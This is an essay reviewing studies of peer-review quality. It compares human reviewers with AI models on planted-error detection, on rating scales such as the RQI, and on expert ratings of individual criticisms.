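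### Three major errors out of nine

In an early study, summarised in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. One group didn't know about the study and received the paper as a normal submission. Its results did not differ significantly from the others', which is reassuring because people who know they are in an experiment might try harder or less hard than usual.

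In Schroter's larger trial, just over 600 BMJ reviewers agreed to review up to three papers over several months. Each paper described a randomised trial and contained nine major and five minor errors that the researchers had added. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%, according to the team's later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). They found only about a fifth of the minor errors (Houghton, *Keep calm and carry on*, 2022). They noticed biased randomisation most often and did particularly badly on errors about the study's context.

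These figures may understate the reviewers' ability. Some probably stopped once they had found enough errors to justify rejection, which is reasonable for unpaid work. Rejection was the right recommendation for papers this poor, and 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended it for the first paper, after finding an average of 2.67 of the nine major errors. Most of them would have given an editor the right verdict without giving the author an adequate list of things to fix.

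Journals also use more than one reviewer, and three independent reviewers who each found 30% of the errors would together find 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported the biased randomisation, so a second and third reviewer would often have reported it too.

### Do highly rated reviewers find more errors?

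Researchers can plant errors in a manuscript to test whether quality ratings measure more than the impression a review makes. Callaham published the most direct test in JAMA in 1998. Over three and a half years, a journal's editors rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a single 1-to-5 scale. Of these reviewers, 124 also reviewed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Their average ratings correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

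A correlation of 0.53 means that the ratings account for about 28% of the variation in flaws found. The underlying relationship is probably stronger, since one manuscript gives only a rough measure of someone's ability to find flaws. But each rating was an average over at least three reviews, so an editor's rating of a single review would predict flaws found less well. The result shows that people whose ordinary reviews are rated highly by editors tend to find more flaws in a test, but not that the higher-rated of two reviews of the same paper contains more correct criticisms.

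Callaham also tried two statistics that a journal could calculate without editors' ratings: how often a reviewer recommends acceptance, and how often the recommendation matches the editor's decision. Both correlated poorly with the ratings and with the number of flaws found. Love and colleagues used agreement with the editor's decision to validate a rating instrument, and these results are further evidence against doing so.

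The best evidence on the RQI comes from the training in Schroter's trial. After the first review, one group received a self-taught course on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. On the second paper, this group found 3.14 major errors on average, almost 50% more than the untrained group's 2.13. Their RQI scores were 2.85 and 2.56, a gap smaller than the usual threshold of 0.4 points, so someone who looked only at the RQI would have concluded that the course had no worthwhile effect.

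However, the RQI was about as sensitive to the course's effect as the error counts were. The course raised RQI scores by about 0.4 standard deviations and error counts by about 0.5. The threshold may be too high, since a review that identifies one more major error seems worth having. The course's effect had mostly faded by the third paper, about six months later, when the groups no longer differed significantly on either measure.

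Review ratings and error detection probably correlate in human reviewers because a careful reader both finds more flaws and writes a fuller review. This correlation, like the one between coverage and quality, may not hold for language models.

### Five hits or seven

Suppose a researcher plants ten errors in a paper and gives it to two reviewers. Reviewer A makes 8 comments, 5 of which describe planted errors. Reviewer B makes 40 comments, 7 of which describe planted errors.

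| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 8 | 40 |
| Planted errors found | 5 | 7 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 70% |
| Precision if every other comment is wrong | 62.5% | 17.5% |
| Precision if every other comment is right | 100% | 100% |

Reviewer B has the higher detection rate, but that rate doesn't measure the quality of the reviewers' other comments, 3 from A and 33 from B. Some of these may be correct, since the paper probably had flaws before any were planted. If B found thirty of those flaws, B is much the better reviewer, but all 33 comments may also be false alarms. Dividing the number of planted errors found by the total number of comments can't show which is true, because it gives only the lowest possible precision.

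An extra comment can raise the detection rate but never lower it, so the measure favours reviewers who write more. Some of their matches will be luck. A reviewer who asks for more detail about the randomisation in every paper will sometimes match a planted error there without having noticed what was wrong. Extra comments also take time to check. At five minutes each, B's additional 32 comments take 160 minutes and reveal two more planted errors. That time is well spent if one of the errors is fatal to the paper, but not if both are slips in a table.

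Researchers can account for how many comments a reviewer makes by capping the number, by counting false alarms on an unaltered copy of the paper, or by having experts judge every criticism. Studies that test AI reviewers with planted errors have tried the first two.

### Early tests with AI reviewers

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) capped the number of guesses that counted when AI systems looked for a known error. It took papers accepted at ICML 2025 and used two language models to insert errors that invalidate one of a paper's main claims, producing 713 altered papers. Each AI system then ranked the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5, the best of five models, had the right passage among its first three in 19.2% of papers and among its first ten in 39.1%, so seven more guesses roughly doubled its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained much less, going from 15.7% to 19.8%,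 so a ranking of models can depend on the cap chosen.

These models are well over a year old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Xi and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that has held up better. In 2023, Liu and Shah gave GPT-4 thirteen papers with planted errors. It did poorly when asked to review the papers and better when asked to look for errors.

Errors of reasoning seem to be especially hard to catch in an ordinary review. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) changed papers so that the conclusions no longer followed from the results, then compared AI reviews of the sound and faulty versions. A reviewer that notices the fault should say more about soundness in its review of the faulty version. They concluded that AI reviewers fail to detect this kind of error.

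*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) later used the same logical errors to test a system that keeps a log of the claims it still has to check. The system reported 27% of the errors, and the best competing system reported 21%. None of these systems used the strongest commercial models, so the low figures don't show how well those models would do. Although ProReviewer missed nearly three-quarters of the errors, human evaluators preferred its reviews to those of every competitor on three of four measures of quality, and LLM judges gave it the highest average score.

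### Twelve AI systems and 357 errors

In the most careful test so far, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were misrepresented citations, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, and general issues such as contradictions between sections, each at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a result whose second decimal place differs between the abstract and the main text, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. To keep the papers realistic, the researchers spread each paper's errors over three copies, with no more than four in any copy. They also had every AI system review an unaltered copy.

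Some systems were a single model given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Claude Code, a programming agent, could also run code and download papers. The team's system, Skepthical, always downloads cited papers and compares them with the text, checks equations with algebra software, recalculates numbers with code, and has models from three companies look for general issues.

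| System | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
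| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | Not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |

The choice of model mattered most. GPT-5.5 and Gemini differed by about 50 points when given the same one-sentence request. The instructions mattered nearly as much for the weaker models. Gemini's detection rate for the machine learning errors was 40 points higher with the long instructions, although its capability was the same in both runs. Detection rates count only the errors a reviewer reports, and a model may detect a discrepancy in the second decimal place but reasonably leave it out of a referee report unless asked for such details.

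Access to tools helped only when the system used them. Given the one-sentence request, Claude Code wrote its report without running any code and found fewer errors than the same model without tools. Given the long instructions, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts in the astrophysics runs and found 91.1% of the numerical errors, the best result in that field. It still never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical always downloads them, and it caught 46.7% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%.

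That advantage disappeared in machine learning, where three systems caught 58% to 60% of the false citations and Skepthical caught 53.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know the machine learning literature well enough to recognise a false citation from memory. General knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, but only 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The overall case for an elaborate system is also weaker than it appears from the table. GPT-5.5 with a shorter version of the instructions found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine learning ones, and Skepthical was not significantly better in either field.

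OpenReviewer-8B found almost none of the known errors, even in machine learning, the field it was trained on. Its developers trained this small model on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. Its size probably explains much of the failure, but the result shows that a model can learn to write like a conference reviewer without learning to check a paper.

### False alarms on unaltered papers

Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of flags on the unaltered copies that are clearly false. In astrophysics, the rate was below 9% for every system except the two small open ones. In machine learning, it was below 10% for most systems, but 11.5% to 22.7% for single models with the long instructions. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. The best systems therefore did not reach their detection rates by flagging everything.

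The false-positive rate is the share of flags that are false, so it can rise even when the number of false flags falls. On the machine learning papers, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but they also reduced its total flags from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. An author would presumably care about both the number and the rate.

A language model first selected the flags to judge and kept only clear claims of error, so vague or debatable comments, which make up much of an ordinary review, don't count for or against a system. A more awkward problem is that Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge the mathematical flags. If that module misreads an equation when it reviews a paper, it may misread it the same way when it judges the flag, and so confirm its own false alarm. This could make Skepthical look more accurate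 than it is. It also casts some doubt on the finding that mathematical flags were the least reliable kind, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags.

### More comments, more hits

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested general-purpose models and two commercial review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. The errors ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims. An LLM judge decided which comments matched a planted error. The last column below is Litvak's count of each system's comments divided by the number of errors the system caught.

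| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
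| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Ranking the systems by number of comments gives the same order as ranking them by errors caught, except that the two versions of GPT-5.5 swap places. Reviewer3 caught the fewest errors, but it also made the fewest comments per error caught.

Part of this is expected, since a better reviewer finds more problems of every kind, planted or not. Volume can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 caught slightly more errors with reasoning than without while making 192 fewer comments. But Litvak did not check whether the unmatched comments were correct, so we can't tell from the table whether systems that commented more found more real problems. Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer errors than the older Opus 4.6, which could mean that it is a worse reviewer or is more selective about what it reports.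 Litvak also warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors.

### Pooling several AI reviewers

The general-purpose models together caught 91 of Litvak's 100 errors, and adding the two commercial services brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. Refine.ink caught the most errors that the best single model missed, but it cost about $50 per paper, or $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents per error for GPT-5.5.

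Litvak takes this to mean that the systems' errors are only partly correlated, which is true, but the correlation is still strong. If the eleven systems in the table had missed errors independently of one another, fewer than one error in 6,000 would have been missed by all of them. The actual figure was seven in 100. Pooling also gives the author much more to read. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, and the list would still be very long after someone removed the duplicates. The pooled detection rate of 93% therefore measures what the systems could find together, not what a person would learn from them in practice.

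All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of altering it. For one of the seven, Litvak removed a paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that gave the result they wanted.

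Omissions are plausibly harder to detect because the reviewer has to know what the paper ought to contain, whereas an altered number contradicts something else on the page. Litvak cites *AbsenceBench*, a test in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when they had both the original and the shortened document. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would have asked about unreported measures, but no human reviewer took the test, and human reviewers have a poor record of noticing missing information. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* describes a study in which reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real randomised trials.

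A larger study gives similar results for single systems. Litvak, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and their best configuration found 71.6% of them.

### Are the AI systems better than people?

The BMJ reviewers' 30% detection rate can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 71%, because the papers and errors were different, and neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues had human experts review their altered papers. The difficulty of a planted error also depends largely on who plants it. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of it, so Litvak replaced it with harder errors, partly by deleting text. With another round of revision, the best score might have been 50% or 90%. A detection rate is informative mainly when several reviewers are tested on the same errors, and this hasn't yet been done with people and current AI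 systems.

Still, the best systems are probably better than a typical reviewer at this task. GPT-5.5 with long instructions, Claude Code and Skepthical found 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors in Zubeldia's papers, including small numerical discrepancies that few people would have the patience to look for. None of the models in these studies is newer than mid-2026, so today's best systems may well do better.

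### Planted errors and real ones

A planted error can be easier to find than a natural one. If someone changes a number in the abstract but not in the results section, a reader can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. A researcher who makes a real mistake in an analysis usually carries it through the whole paper, so the abstract, tables and conclusion share the error and don't contradict each other.

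A system's overall detection rate depends on how common each kind of error is in real papers, which nobody knows. A system that finds 90% of numerical errors and 30% of omissions would find 78% of all errors if four out of five were numerical, but 42% if four out of five were omissions. Litvak spread the errors evenly over many categories, and Zubeldia and colleagues used equal numbers of each type, but there is no reason to think that errors in real papers are evenly distributed.

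One small study suggests that omissions are common. Gretchen Purcell and Frank Davidoff, also in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, compared seven submitted manuscripts with the versions published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Of 206 substantive changes, 46% dealt with missing information and only 7% with inaccuracies. These changes cover only the problems that reviewers and editors noticed, not the ones they missed. But if the proportions are roughly typical, tests made mostly of altered numbers and equations will overstate how well AI reviewers do on real papers.

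Litvak considered using the AI systems' results to estimate how often each type of error occurs in real papers. If the systems catch only 10% of planted errors of some type, one could assume that real papers contain ten times as many as the systems report. The method fails for any type of error that no system catches, because the reported count is zero and multiplying it by any number still gives zero.

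These studies also relied heavily on language models. In Zubeldia's, one model wrote the errors for each field, and a panel of three models from different companies decided whether each review had found them. The panel was unanimous in 93.5% of cases. That is well above chance, because the systems found roughly 40% of the errors overall, and three judges guessing at that rate would be unanimous only about 27% of the time. But judges that agree can all be wrong, and a person checked the panel's decisions for only one paper. Litvak spot-checked the errors and the matches, and admits some unease about not checking all 100 by hand.

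Models did not appear to be better at finding the kind of errors they write themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine learning errors in Zubeldia's study but found fewer of them than GPT-5.5 or Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 of the 713 errors in FLAWS and came last of the five models.

The largest limitation of planted errors is that they test only the part of reviewing that has a right answer. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately excluded novelty, significance and the adequacy of a paper's experiments, because there is usually no agreed truth to compare a review with. Their totals also count a subtle general issue, which can be a typing error, as much as an abstract that contradicts the paper's results. A reviewer who ignores the typing error but explains why the whole study can't answer its question would lose a point and get no credit for the explanation.

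## How do AI-written reviews score on scales built for human ones?

Researchers can compare AI and human reviews without planting errors, by scoring both with a form editors already use. Alahdab, Franco and colleagues did this at the BMJ with the RQI in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*. Five models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed each submission from the same prompt, and an experienced editor scored their reviews along with two human reviews of the same submission. The preliminary results cover 35 reviews of five submissions, 25 by models and 10 by people.

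| RQI question | AI mean (SD) | Human mean (SD) | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses of the method | 4.12 (0.53) | 2.70 (0.95) | 1.42 | < 0.001 |
| Writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 (0.79) | 1.80 (0.63) | 1.92 | < 0.001 |
| Constructiveness | 4.00 (0.58) | 3.00 (1.05) | 1.00 | 0.004 |

These gaps are large for a five-point scale, but the p-values overstate their certainty. The test treats the 35 reviews as independent, although they concern only five papers. If each paper counts once, there are five pairs of averages to compare, and a rank test on five pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, even if the AI reviews average higher on all five papers.

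A second editor might also have seen much smaller gaps. In the surgical study described earlier, two assessors' estimates of the gap between two groups of reviews differed by 1.6 points on one RQI question. Alahdab and colleagues don't mention hiding which reviews came from models, and five reviews written from one prompt may be easy to recognise even without labels. The safest conclusion is that one editor found these AI reviews clearly better on three of the eight questions. The team planned to add a second editor, a survey of authors and results for 200 submissions to four BMJ journals, but had apparently published none of these by early December 2026.

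### Telling raters about AI

In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski tested how much scores change when raters know that AI may have been involved in a review. In 2024, 73 people rated reviews of physics, mathematics and machine learning manuscripts from 0 to 5. The reviews were written by AI tools, by people, or by both together. Half of the raters were told that AI might be involved and had to pick out the AI-generated reviews. They gave an average score of 3.0, while the uninformed raters gave 3.7. This 0.7-point difference is larger than the 0.5-point difference between human reviews (3.3) and those by the best AI tool working alone (3.8).

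The raters identified AI reviews with 39% accuracy, not significantly different from chance (p = 0.44). Livaudais and Iourovitski don't say how many labels the raters chose from. Guessing would give 50% accuracy with two labels and about 33% with three (human, AI and mixed). Since the raters couldn't tell the reviews apart, suspicion that a review was AI-written probably lowered the scores of human reviews too. An editor who can recognise the AI reviews might mark down only those, so a lack of blinding at the BMJ could have made the models look worse than they were.

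People working with Symby, a specialised reviewing tool, scored highest, at 4.2. Both of the study's researchers work for the company that makes Symby. Expectations also affected the people who wrote reviews. Those who were told that AI might augment their reviews, whether or not it did, averaged 3.6, compared with 3.2 for the others. This 0.4-point difference is twice the gain from adding Claude Sonnet 3 to a human reviewer.

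### Near the top of the scale

Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, took more care over blinding. They collected 77 human reviews of 40 cardiology journal manuscripts, half accepted and half rejected, and generated 41 reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews in one template, removing bullet points, typical AI headings and formulaic openings. Two editors who didn't know the source of any review scored each one from 0 to 2 on seven qualities.

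The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, and the human ones 11.4. They scored significantly higher on everything except politeness, including precision, which covers the accuracy of the critique (1.90 against 1.44). Investigators had removed the formatting, so it can't be the only reason raters prefer AI reviews, though those investigators knew which reviews were AI-written.

The models' recommendations were no better, however. They matched the journal's decision on 27 of 40 papers (67.5%), while the majority vote of human reviewers matched it on 23 of the 32 papers without a tie (71.9%). Zancanaro and colleagues call the AI reviews non-inferior on this measure, but the sample is too small to show this. If the two groups are treated as independent, the models could plausibly be anywhere from 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better. The models also ran in "deep research" mode,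 which normally includes web searches, and all 40 papers were eventually published. A search could therefore have turned up the published version of an accepted paper, which would name the journal.

Another problem is that the average AI review lost less than one point out of 14, which leaves little room to distinguish a good AI review from a mediocre one. AI scores were also close to the maximum in *Comparing AI-generated and human peer reviews* (Marrella, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). One hand surgeon rated reviews of 11 articles on 20 items from ARCADIA, using a scale of 1 to 5. Two versions of ChatGPT scored 4.8 and 4.9, while human reviews averaged 2.8 for the journals that accepted the articles and 3.2 for those that rejected them. ChatGPT recommended acceptance at least 95% of the time. Another journal did accept each of these articles after the first rejected it, so the recommendations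 may not be wrong, but they give little help to an editor who has to choose between papers.

### A scale on which people win

Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, got the opposite result on manuscripts from three ophthalmology journals. They compared human reviews with reviews by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, scoring the reviews of a sample of 200 papers from 0 to 3 on four qualities. The human reviews scored higher on all four.

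Part of this comes from the scale. For detail, the human average was 2.35 and both models scored exactly 1.00, the score for naming a section of the paper without a line number. Neither model ever gave a line number, probably because they weren't asked to. One more sentence in the prompt might have closed much of this gap without making the criticisms any deeper. The RQI has the reverse problem, since it favours commenting on everything, which models do by default.

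The scale is a less likely explanation for other results. ChatGPT brought up novelty in 75% of its reviews, sample size in 60% and clarity in 50%, and the models often just took these points from the manuscript's limitations section. Each model recommended rejecting 2% of the full set of 300 manuscripts, compared with 73% for the human reviewers. In one case, reviewers rejected a manuscript on a surgical technique because the technique added cost without a clear advantage over the standard operation, while the models recommended accepting the manuscript.

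These models are old, and newer ones do better. King and Worthington mention another comparison of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But in their own study, with Claude Opus 4.8 and well-paid human experts, the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the judge and the area of review.

### High ratings and uninformative verdicts

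The August 2026 study by Fichtl and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a high overall score can overstate a review's quality. Three models reviewed 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers that *Nature Communications* later published. GPT-5 then rated the reviews from 1 to 7. For the ICLR papers, the researchers also compared the scores each reviewer gave.

| Reviewer | Rating of its reviews, ICLR | Rating of its reviews, *Nature Communications* | Average score it gave ICLR papers | Accepted minus rejected papers | Correlation with human scores |
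|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 7.9 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Human | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.53 | – |

Qwen3 is the most informative case because the judge wasn't rating its own reviews. Qwen3's ICLR reviews scored far higher than the human ones (4.4 out of 5 for evidence, compared with 2.5). Yet Qwen3 gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same scores. It also raised only 26% of the human reviewers' concerns that GPT-5.5 had classed as "essential", while GPT-5 raised 46%.

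The human reviewers' gap of 1.53 points is not a fair target, since their scores helped determine which papers were accepted. GPT-5 did better than it may seem, because its correlation of 0.62 with the average human score is about the same as the 0.575 between two human committees at NeurIPS 2021. A model can write good comments and still attach an inflated score, so a useless score doesn't prove that the comments are useless. But an editor who saw only the 5.8 for Qwen3's reviews would have no reason to suspect that its verdicts were so uninformative.

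### A constructed example

An invented paper and the two invented critiques below illustrate how a rating on the RQI can go wrong. The paper's authors built a model to predict, on the day heart patients leave hospital, which of them will be readmitted within 30 days. They trained it on patients from two hospitals, tested it on patients from a third, and report 99% accuracy. Table 2 lists the model's 20 inputs, one of which is "days until next admission".

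Critique A:

> Preventing readmissions is important because they are costly and distressing. The model extends earlier risk scores by using routine records, but the authors should explain more clearly how it differs from those scores. The large sample is a strength. The main weakness is that the authors tested the model on the same patients they used to train it, so the 99% accuracy in Table 3 is inflated. They should test it on patients from a separate hospital. Table 1 would be clearer if it showed each hospital separately, and the authors could cut the discussion by a third. They should also soften their claim that hospitals can adopt the model now, because nobody has tried it in daily practice.

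Critique B:

> Table 2 lists "days until next admission" among the inputs. Nobody knows this number when a patient leaves hospital, and any value up to 30 means the patient came back within 30 days, which is what the model is supposed to predict. The 99% accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model can predict readmission. The authors should remove this input, retrain the model and report the new accuracy.

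Critique A's main objection is false, because the authors did test the model on a separate hospital. Critique B's only objection is correct and fatal. A rater who reads the critiques but doesn't check them against the paper could reasonably score them like this:

| RQI question | A | Reason | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Importance | 3 | Explains briefly why readmissions matter | 1 | No comment |
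| 2. Originality | 3 | Mentions earlier risk scores, without references | 1 | No comment |
| 3. Method | 4 | Names a strength and an apparently serious weakness | 4 | Identifies one decisive weakness clearly, but nothing else |
| 4. Writing and tables | 4 | Makes two specific suggestions | 1 | No comment |
| 5. Constructiveness | 5 | Offers a remedy for every complaint | 3 | Offers one clear remedy |
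| 6. Evidence | 4 | Supports most points with a table or a reason | 5 | Fully supports its only claim |
| 7. Interpretation | 4 | Challenges the main conclusion and gives a reason | 2 | Rejects the accuracy claim, but doesn't discuss the conclusions further |
| **Mean** | **3.86** | | **2.43** | |

Critique A scores 1.43 points higher, more than three times the 0.4-point difference that researchers usually treat as meaningful. An editor who relied on Critique A would ask for a test the authors had already done, and might then publish a worthless model.

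Checking the false objection could lower A's scores for method, constructiveness and evidence, but it would not fully solve the problem. Even if the rater lowered all three to 1, A's total would be 17, the same as B's. A fair rater wouldn't go that low, since A's smaller comments are sensible, so A would still score higher.

Without learning anything more about the paper, B's author could also raise the review's mean score by one point, to 3.43, by copying A's comments on importance, originality and writing. Goldberg and colleagues found a similar effect with real raters, who gave higher scores to reviews padded with repetition.

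### Why breadth used to mean something

Covering many topics was a fair sign of effort when people wrote their own reviews, because it took careful reading. Breadth still describes what a review contains, but it is no longer a useful sign of effort. A language model could produce A's comments on importance and originality from the abstract alone, so they don't show whether it compared the inputs in Table 2 with the claim in the title. The same is true when a human reviewer asks a model to turn two rough notes into a full report.

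AI can also easily produce the form of an argument. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The AI reviews had more explicit arguments and connected more parts of a paper, while human reviewers more often raised higher-order weaknesses, such as those in a paper's contribution or framing. Prompts that stressed the importance of the problem and whether the claims matched the evidence narrowed some of the differences, but mostly made the AI reviews even more formally argued.

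A longer list of comments gives an author more chances to fix something if the comments are right and include the important ones. Biswas and colleagues report that authors at AAAI rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, but 49.4% of the survey's respondents agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Li notes that respondents ranked poor big-picture judgment, nitpicking and verbosity highest among the weaknesses.

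### Which questions are still worth asking

Evidence (question 6) is still the most useful of the RQI's questions for AI reviews, provided the rater finds each cited table or passage in the paper and checks whether it supports the criticism. In the example, Table 3 reports 99% accuracy, so A's citation is real, but the table doesn't show that the authors reused their training patients, and the methods section shows that they didn't. Counting citations would miss this error. It would also inflate GPT-5's scores, because its reviews refer to specific parts of the paper far more often than human reviews do.

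The question about method is informative if the rater checks whether the stated weakness exists and whether the result would survive it. For the question about interpretation, the rater should compare the claims the reviewer attributes to the authors with the paper's text, since a reviewer can easily criticise a claim that nobody made. Originality is worth scoring when the reviewer names earlier work. A rater who knows the field can then check that the work exists and did the same thing.

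Constructiveness scores for AI reviews need more caution. Fichtl and colleagues found that human reviewers attached a recommendation to 69% of the weaknesses they raised, while the three models did so for 97% to 100%. The presence of a suggestion is therefore almost no evidence of an AI review's quality. The rater has to check whether the authors have already done what the suggestion asks, and whether it would resolve a real problem with a reasonable amount of work. The amount of work matters because the models asked for new experiments or analyses more often than human reviewers, who more often asked for clarifications or changes to the text.

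Comments on the topic's importance carry little information, because a model can write them by paraphrasing the paper's introduction. Comments on writing and tables are easy to verify and may help the author, but the paper's conclusions seldom depend on them. A rater can ignore tone unless the review is rude.

Checking every criticism in a review with 36 of them would take hours. A rater with little time should start with the objection that would most affect the decision. For critique A, reading one paragraph of the paper's methods section is enough to show that the critique's main objection is wrong.

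Generic comments are harder to catch this way, because a request for a larger sample can look specific in a single review. Moshirfar and colleagues noticed the repetition only because they had hundreds of reviews by the same models. A journal could check for repetition by having a model review ten unrelated papers. Criticisms that appear in most of the reviews would get no credit unless the rater confirms that they identify a real problem in the paper being reviewed.

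## What changes when each criticism is rated separately?

In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists checked 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. For each paper, the journal had published the original reviews and the authors had posted the manuscript as it stood before review, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the AI reviews, working as agents that could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web. The researchers split the human reviews into separate criticisms by hand.

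### From correct to significant to well supported

The scientists judged each criticism for correctness, then significance, then evidence, and stopped if it failed at any step. For example, one paper reported 800 measurements a second and analysed frequencies up to 400 hertz, but Gemini pointed out that the code supplied with the paper limited the device to about two a second.

The rater first compares the paper's text with the code to see whether the main point is correct, and must answer "not correct" if there is even slight doubt. The rater then judges the point's significance on three levels. The middle level is for points worth keeping that don't directly improve the paper, such as typing errors, and the bottom level is for points the review would be better without. This criticism is significant because two measurements a second can't capture anything close to 400 hertz, so nobody could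 reproduce the results with this code. Finally, the rater decides whether the reviewer supported the point well enough. Both scientists who rated this criticism judged it correct and well enough supported, and gave it the top level for significance. Kim and colleagues call such a criticism "fully positive".

Other criticisms failed at an earlier stage of the rating. Claude's criticism that a study of future air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models was incorrect, because the paper contains an equation that corrects for it. GPT-5.2's criticism of reported battery efficiencies above 100% was correct, but both raters gave it the lowest significance rating because values slightly over 100% are a familiar measurement artefact in battery research.

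### Why GPT-5.2 came out ahead

The main comparison is with the "top-rated human", the human reviewer whom the rating scientist considered the best for each paper. Averaged over papers, 92.3% of this reviewer's criticisms were correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude and 81.9% for Gemini. But 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were fully positive, compared with 48.2% of the top-rated human's. Claude's 53.1% and Gemini's 50.2% were not significantly different from the top-rated human's rate.

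The raw counts show where criticisms dropped out. They are counts of ratings, so a criticism that two scientists rated appears twice.

| Reviewer | Ratings | Correct | Correct and significant | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 1,139 | 1,066 (93.6%) | 570 (50.0%) | 544 (47.8%) |
| Lowest-rated human | 833 | 716 (86.0%) | 272 (32.7%) | 244 (29.3%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 384 (86.9%) | 260 (58.8%) | 259 (58.6%) |
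| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 402 (84.6%) | 261 (54.9%) | 260 (54.7%) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 380 (82.6%) | 249 (54.1%) | 236 (51.3%) |

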